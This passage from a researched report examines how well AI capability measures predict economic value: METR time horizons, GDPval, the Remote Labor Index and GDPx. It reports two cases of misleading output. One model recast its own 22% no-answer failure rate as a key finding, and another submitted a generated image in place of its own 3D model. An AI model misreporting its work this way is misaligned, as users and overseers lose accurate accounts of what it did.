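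Employers then changed how they chose workers. After the launch, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that people wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Workers who still wrote careful letters by hand therefore lost some of the benefit of doing so. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which may favor established workers over newcomers. The tool may not be the only cause of these changes, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch.

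People can also react to a technology before it affects them. Heckman and colleagues varied what students expect in their tuition simulation. When students foresaw the fall in graduate pay, few additional students enrolled, even in the short run. If they instead expected wages to stay the same, the initial rise in enrollment was much closer to the 5.3% in the fixed-wage estimate. So a forecaster also has to predict what people will expect. For example, teenagers who expect AI to replace programmers may avoid computer science degrees years before they could have applied for a programming job.

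### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, stated the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

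According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, little is known early on about a new technology's effects because the technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Factory owners could not see the full value of electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories, and by then going back to steam would have meant rebuilding them again.

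Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma he described. They include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. For AI, the remedies are an argument for releases that a developer can narrow or withdraw, at least while the effects are unclear.

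The dilemma has exceptions. Active Site, for example, did not have to wait for an attack to learn something about how much models help beginners in a laboratory. The dilemma is most serious for effects that come from widespread use, because only widespread use can test them completely.

### Misuse also depends on other people

An uplift trial measures only part of what determines the total harm from misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If a model doubles both the number of attackers and the chance of success, the expected harm quadruples, but a trial with volunteers detects only the increase in the chance of success.

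Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and that no single factor was the main contributor in every scenario. The nine cybersecurity experts they asked for estimates on one scenario differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The team does not yet recommend using its exact figures for decisions, but the pattern suggests that trials address one of the easier parts of the problem.

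Defenders also cause interference. An attacker gains less from a model that finds software flaws if software companies have the same model and repair the flaws first. General access could even leave attackers worse off than before. Cybersecurity therefore resembles the economic case more closely than biology does. In biology, vaccines and hospitals affect the eventual harm but not the laboratory work.

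A trial can still be enough for a decision about misuse. If a lack of skill has been stopping people from making a weapon, and a trial shows that a model removes this obstacle, the developer has a strong reason to add safeguards even if it can only very roughly estimate how many people would try. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, someone could know the cost saving precisely and still not know whether the firms will gain at all.

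### When only one firm has the model

The argument from interference is also weaker for some economic effects. If only one trading firm or laboratory has a model, the quantity of interest is exactly E[Y(1, others 0) − Y(0, others 0)], the expected effect of having the model when nobody else does. Before selling a fund exclusive access to a model, a developer could test the model's predictions against recent news and share prices.

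Even this test could mislead the fund, because simulated trades do not move prices as real trades do. Real trades particularly move the share prices of small companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang found some of the strongest predictions, so a fund investing a large sum might earn much less than the simulated trades did. The developer would also have to know that no rival was about to sell a similar model to other funds.

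A laboratory that is the only user of its own model avoids some of this guesswork, because no other adopter's use of the model affects how much it gains. But it may still need to reorganize, and it may find uses that nobody tested.

### What economic models would need to know

Economists predict what happens when whole markets adjust, as Heckman and colleagues did for tuition. So a developer might hope to forecast an AI model's effects before release by combining a trial result with an economic model.

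Munro and colleagues consider the case where people affect one another only through market prices. An ordinary trial measures the direct effect, the average gain at fixed prices. The indirect effect depends on how much the treatment shifts supply and demand, how far prices must move to balance them again, and how much those price changes alter people's results. To calculate it, a researcher needs price elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. Munro and colleagues suggest estimating these by making small random changes to prices during the experiment. An online marketplace can do this by varying its fees, but an AI developer cannot vary the price of legal services or the wages of claims clerks.

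In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) come closer to a forecast someone could have made in advance. They also studied Freelancer.com, and estimated an economic model using only data from before language models spread. They then simulated a market in which employers can no longer learn anything about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often than in the original market, and average wages were 5% lower.

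In principle, an economist with access to the platform's records could have done the same calculation before ChatGPT existed. It required estimates of how much employers would pay for ability, how well applications revealed it, and whether better workers also cost more to hire, none of which came from testing a language model. But the economist would also have had to think to study cover letters, and to assume that adoption of language models would make them worthless as a signal of ability.

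Cui and colleagues found no evidence that wages or overall hiring on the platform changed after the cover-letter tool arrived, although they call this result preliminary. It does not refute Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which assumed that cover letters lost all their value as a signal. On the platform, the tool helped to write about 17% of the letters, and well-matched letters still had some value. But anyone who had used the simulation to forecast 2023 would probably have expected too large a change.

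A developer forecasting a new model's effect on an industry would therefore need to know at least how many firms will adopt it, how quickly they will do so, what reorganizing will cost them, how buyers will respond to lower prices, and when rivals will have something as good. A pre-release test measures the savings on particular tasks. Economic statistics can help estimate buyers' responses, and the developer may know what it intends to charge. Nobody has data on the future adoption of an unreleased model, so economists have to use several assumptions and report a range.

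In the ten-firm example, even with a perfect estimate of the cost saving, that range runs from no gain for the firms to an extra 20 per unit for one of them. A finance ministry could prepare for both outcomes, but a developer could not use the range as a release threshold without first deciding which assumptions to accept.

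## Task time horizons as a proxy

Most tests of AI models produce a percentage that means little outside the test. A task time horizon instead measures a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. It is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and people now cite it in arguments about investment, jobs and whether to slow AI development. Employers also buy work by the hour, so a longer horizon can look like a larger economic advantage.

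### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

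METR then timed skilled professionals as they did the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. It had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Next, METR ran each model on the same tasks about eight times, with software tools that let it write and run code, and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a curve:

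p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses h and β separately for each model so that the curve fits the model's results as closely as possible. A task of length h gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a logistic, or S-shaped, function of the logarithm of t. To find the 80% horizon, METR sets p to 0.8 and solves for t, which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

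METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Rounding h to 12 hours (720 minutes) gives (1/4)^(1/β) = 70/720, so β is about 0.59. For an 8-hour task, t/h is 2/3 and the predicted chance of success is 56%. For a 40-hour task it is 33%, although this is an extrapolation because none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. Because the curve is shallow, a task five times as long is only moderately less likely to succeed, but a manager who wants four successes out of five has to stick to tasks of about an hour.

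A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the model would succeed at would get much more out of it than the 50% figure suggests.

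### Shorter doubling times and a change of tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports an estimated doubling time since 2023 of 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 days on the old one, even though the models had not changed. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the trend steeper. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

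The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about seven hours by November 2026. The 27-hour and seven-hour figures are based on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the tasks alone.

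Even people close to the measurements expected slower progress. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra writes that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. November's 27 hours is within Cotra's range, but it was measured using tasks that were not in the set the forecast was based on.

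### Work that a computer cannot score

The new tasks also included open-ended tests of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results.

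The gap probably comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easiest when a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is harder to reward, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of ability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

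Models are also improving at hard-to-score work, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but they are still worse at it than at checkable tasks and may be improving more slowly. This gap matters for economic advantage because deciding which product to build or which experiment to run can be worth more than carrying out the decision, and a time horizon computed from checkable tasks leaves out most of that work. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar contrast inside AI companies. Agents there could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker where they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary.

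Measurement has become harder partly because the models have become too capable for the existing tests. In May 2026, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build because somebody has to spend days doing each one to time it. In its January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. A reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that longer tasks are also less valid as tests, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. They involve colleagues, changing instructions and knowledge of earlier work.

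Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade, so performance on these tasks can overestimate real-world performance. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that to avoid this entirely, METR would essentially have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories use in training.

### How precise is twelve hours?

The horizon of a leading model depends heavily on a few tasks and on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Few of METR's tasks were hard enough to show the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. When METR left out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing a handful of AI engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, caused almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public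 tasks.

A model's 50% horizon can get shorter when its results improve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Occasional failures on trivial tasks lower the left end of the fitted curve and make it shallower, which moves its midpoint, the 50% horizon, towards longer tasks.

The human timings are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. One attempt to correct for this noise would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Most alternative methods give results within METR's published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each direction.

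Equal steps on METR's graph also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at a steady rate in tasks longer than those now available.

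They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, this score matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks even if the hours on its axis are somewhat misleading.

### From hours of work to economic value

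METR times people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer working on a company's code for the first time. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a 12-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. A firm deciding whether to replace an experienced employee would want to know the shorter time.

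Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. Multiplying a software horizon by the number of office workers therefore wouldn't give a valid estimate of jobs at risk.

Even within software, the time a task takes a human does not always predict whether a model can do it. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses freelance jobs with real prices, and METR notes that a job's price did not correlate with whether a model could do it. METR would have expected the expensive jobs to be harder for models, because a higher price should usually mean more hours of engineering. Kwa, who led the original work, admits not knowing why they weren't.

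The time horizon also leaves out cost. A model that finishes an eight-hour task for $5 and one that finishes it for $5,000 can have the same horizon, but only the first would be a bargain for most employers. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, covers ways to compare agents by how their performance changes with spending and how it compares with people's. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as a way to calculate when agents become more expensive than people.

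The largest cost that time horizons leave out may be the time people spend checking the model's work. Suppose a firm gives Opus 4.6 an 8-hour task, on which the curve predicts a 56% chance of success. If a failed attempt is useless, an employee has to do the whole task by hand 44% of the time, which averages 3.5 hours. If checking takes one hour, the firm spends an average of 4.5 hours of labor instead of eight. If checking takes five hours, it spends 8.5 and would have done better without the model, even though the model's time horizon is the same.

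*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Naam calculates that the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times the figure for Google's. Part of the gap could arise because Naam converted the 26.7 hours from a general capability index, rather than using a METR measurement, and because some tasks in the company records may have been impossible as set. But real requests are also vaguer and depend more on context than test tasks, and METR's findings suggest that models do worse on such work.

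### Code that passes the test but not the reviewer

A study by METR measured one part of this gap directly. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which a model fixes a reported problem in open-source software, and an automatic grader runs the repaired code to see if it works. Open-source projects apply a stricter standard, in which a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the software.

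In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Because reviewers disagree with one another, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR adjusted the models' results accordingly.

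Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic grader. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the grader did. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or did not fix the problem.

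METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Newer models may also do better. The study found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference shrank when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

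The result matters for forecasts because employers pay for work they can use. A company that planned its staffing from the automatic score would overlook the hours its engineers would spend rejecting and repairing code. METR suggests that the result makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

### Witkin's case against the graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's time-horizon graph. Witkin points out that in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which more closely resemble real work. By Witkin's count, around a third of the task families in METR's main set had published solutions that models may have seen in training.

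Witkin is most critical of the human timings. METR had around three successful attempts per task, many by people recruited through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so most had a financial reason to work slowly. METR calculated its margins of error as if the resulting times were exact. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks.

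METR concedes much of this. In *Time horizon limitations*, Kwa says that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements, and that he has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But Kwa defends the trend, because if every timing is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues also found that models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, although they did worse on the messier ones.

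Witkin answers that the errors need not be uniform. Experts might finish the longest tasks in a fraction of the recorded time while saving little on the short ones, which would make the true curve flatter. This is a good objection, but it weakens the case for recent acceleration much more than the case for long-run growth. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026, which is a little over 14 doublings, or one every six months. If the 12 hours should be 2.4, the doubling time only rises to seven months. But the horizon was about one hour in early 2025. If that figure is right and the later one is five times too long, the doubling time over that year rises from just over three months to more than nine.

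Kwa acknowledges a version of this problem, which Cunningham had raised: because METR estimated the lengths of most long tasks, it could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, accounted for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. Individual horizons changed a lot, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, correcting for that could change the doubling time.

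### Pace, jobs, profit and leads

The trend is good evidence that the length of software tasks models can do is growing quickly. A planner could use it to set a range. Over a year, the horizon would grow a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubled every 3.6 months. Even threefold growth would be a reason to prepare for models that can do much more than today's.

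Nobody can predict job losses from the trend alone. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 reaches 98% at tasks of about one minute, but METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability properly. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. The remaining failures may be more complicated, so each could take a person longer to fix. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal evidence to study the effect of AI on research there.

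Time horizons are an even weaker proxy for profit, which also depends on what the model costs to run and, as with the ten firms, on whether competitors have it too.

A horizon is also a poor measure of one developer's lead over another. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with a 20% longer horizon than its rival is about one month ahead, and a model with twice the horizon is 3.6 months ahead. METR's margin of error for a single model often covers either gap. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's measured horizon, but Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Outsiders often lack even this comparison on release day. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation and publishes results only for models that are already public. It also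 skips some leading models.

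## Tests built from paid occupational work

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would draft a contract or redesign a bathroom. An occupational task evaluation tests such work directly. Its designers choose occupations, collect samples of work from people who do it for a living, and give a model the same instructions and files those people had. Experts then judge the model's deliverable, the finished product a client or manager would receive, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or an animated video.

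Developers can run these tests before release, and the results seem closer to economic value than exam scores do. But results vary widely between tests. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat experienced professionals in 39% of comparisons in one test. In another, it completed only 1.7% of projects well enough for a client to accept.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI released *GDPval*, a test built from paid occupational work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). To choose the occupations, the company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, including finance, manufacturing and health care. In each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily.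 The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and GPT-4o classified each one as digital or not. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to create tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced. At least three reviewers checked every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks. Half take a professional four hours or less, but a few take weeks.

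OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and graded models on those. An expert from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more deliverables without being told which one a person made. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model could take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The experts could sometimes guess where a deliverable came from, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

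Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, where experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 39%. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while the other leading models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. All these models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. But OpenAI published enough detail to show what a score on such a test means.

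### From a win rate to hours saved

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals. To estimate how much time they would actually save, Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's work is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, the model's time (M) was about 4.5 minutes, the professional's review time (R) was 109 minutes, the time the task takes without a model (H) was 404 minutes, and the model's win rate (w) was 0.39. The total time, M + R + (1 − w)H, is 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. A professional using GPT-4o would have been slower than one working alone. At GPT-5's speed, a model needs a win rate above about 28% to save any time.

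This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it treats every losing deliverable as useless. When OpenAI asked other experts to review the losing deliverables, they rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, 23% as better than the professional's, and about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If those ratings are typical, about 80% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, twice the share that won.

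### Freelance projects that a client would accept

GPT-5's much lower score came from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025. Most of its 240 projects are completed jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on the online platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include 3D product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

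A model gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the test launched, the best AI agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were obvious. Agents delivered videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, and files that would not open.

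The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from giving the agents more resources. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that critiqued their drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. Fable 5's spending limit was $150 per project, up from the original $30 reported in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. This is a reasonable way to test a model, since a real client would also want good tools. But the median project cost $200, so a client who spent the full $150 would save little on many of the projects Fable 5 could do.

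### One organization's own work

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a broader test, with more than 1,000 computer-based tasks from 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. Each task has an outcome that a grader can verify. In the paper's first results, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 59.3% on the test.

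The two figures are compatible because the first covers only the hardest tasks. Scores also depend on how a test counts partial success. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported in June that GPT-5.5 had passed 24% of all the tasks but had a mean score of 42.8%. Anyone comparing a launch score with an earlier result needs to know whether each is a pass rate or a mean score.

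The research group Epoch AI ran a much narrower test, using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work.

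In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The paper calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

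Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie for first place on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company choosing between them on the index alone would not have known about the 17-point difference on this work. The tasks were few and came from a single organization, so the difference might be smaller or reversed elsewhere.

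The finding that no model met the standard is also less surprising than it sounds. Epoch had earlier removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and its staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops the tasks that models master, models will always look unready on the rest, and the dropped tasks may be the ones employers want to know about.

### Why the scores disagree

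*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, a 2026 paper, recommends stating, for every work test, the activity it represents, the setting, what the worker has to produce, and which part of the result is scored. The tests described here differ on all four points.

GDPval's requests include the full context of the task, whereas many employees have to work out what their manager wants and where to find the data. To see how much the context helps, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing hints such as where to look in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. *APEX-Agents* (2026) supplies context more realistically by placing models in 33 simulated workplaces with the documents and software that bankers, consultants or lawyers would use.

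The grading standards differ too. GDPval's experts choose the better of two deliverables, the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept, and Epoch requires a model to meet every criterion. But the different standards probably don't explain why GPT-5 scored so differently on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. By the experts' ratings, most of its GDPval deliverables were usable, so a standard based on acceptance should have raised its score.

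The type of file is a likelier explanation. Mazeika and colleagues point out that many freelance projects require a worker to check something visually, such as a building or a game, and that the agents often could not see or fix their own mistakes. Much of GDPval is documents, slides and spreadsheets, though it includes some video and design files. Even within GDPval, the ranking changed with the format, as GPT-5 did best on plain text and Claude did best on everything else.

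Whether a model performs as well as a professional also depends on which professionals it is compared with. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports a test in which 55 people and Claude Fable 5 built financial models to value companies. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 69.9 and finance students 53.1. Fable 5 scored 53.4 and took about 20 minutes, while the people took more than three hours. A developer could truthfully advertise that the model matches people trained in finance, even though it scored far below the analysts a bank employs.

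An average score can hide how often a model's work is good enough to use. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 80%, but it meets all ten only 11% of the time. If it improves to 95% on each requirement, its average rises by 15 points, while the share of flawless projects rises from 11% to 60%. In practice, failures tend to occur together, which narrows the gap between the average and the share of flawless projects. Even so, a model can score well on a test that averages across requirements and close to zero on one that counts only complete success, and the second score can rise very quickly as the model improves.

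### Graders that fall behind the models

Expert grading is slow and expensive, which is a serious problem for a developer with a few days between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety therefore built automated graders. OpenAI's grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI does not consider its grader a full substitute for experts.

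The Center for AI Safety adjusted its automated judge until it gave the right average score to four older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator rather than from its own 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A judge can only catch this by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and current models are weak at operating 3D software.

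This matters before release because an unreleased model is always newer than the models that developers used to adjust the judge. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so a developer could use such a judge to find out whether a new model is better than its predecessor, but not what share of the work the new model can do.

Human graders may have more trouble as models improve. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time and needed about 11 minutes per project, but almost every deliverable failed, which made agreement easy. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to decline as the work becomes more complex.

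### Which work to sample

The results of a test apply to the whole economy only if its tasks are representative of it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared tests of AI agents with data on human occupations and found systematic mismatches between the work the tests concentrate on and the work where labor and economic value are concentrated. GDPval reduces this problem by selecting occupations by sector and total pay. But it has five published tasks for each occupation, so its overall score gives a small occupation as much weight as one with millions of workers. A labor ministry would have to reweight the results, and the estimates for individual jobs would be very rough because each would be based on only five tasks.

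Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few sectors that can use the best models profitably. Their test, also called GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

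The better approach depends on the question. Estimating how many office workers a model could affect requires tasks from ordinary occupations, including the dull ones. But whether a model will give its owner a lead over rivals probably depends far more on its skill at designing chips or speeding up AI research than on its skill at writing property listings, so SemiAnalysis has a good case on that question.

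SemiAnalysis chose the fields based on a forecast of where the money will be, so a high score cannot show that the forecast is right. The company also has an interest in its product's success. It made the tasks so difficult that almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law at launch. This leaves room to measure future models, but a law firm cannot learn from the scores what routine work current models can do.

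*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. Epoch ranked them in the opposite order. Safety filters, which block some requests about biology, cybersecurity and alignment, lowered both models' scores, but OpenAI still led when SemiAnalysis excluded those fields and gave partial credit. The two tests probably reward different abilities. Epoch's tasks depend heavily on editorial judgment and presentation, while GDPx focuses on very hard technical problems.

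The filters also make a model's value harder to forecast, because a developer may test the model without them while customers get the filtered version. In biology or cybersecurity, that value therefore depends partly on safeguards that the developer may still be adjusting at launch.

### Selling points without a threshold

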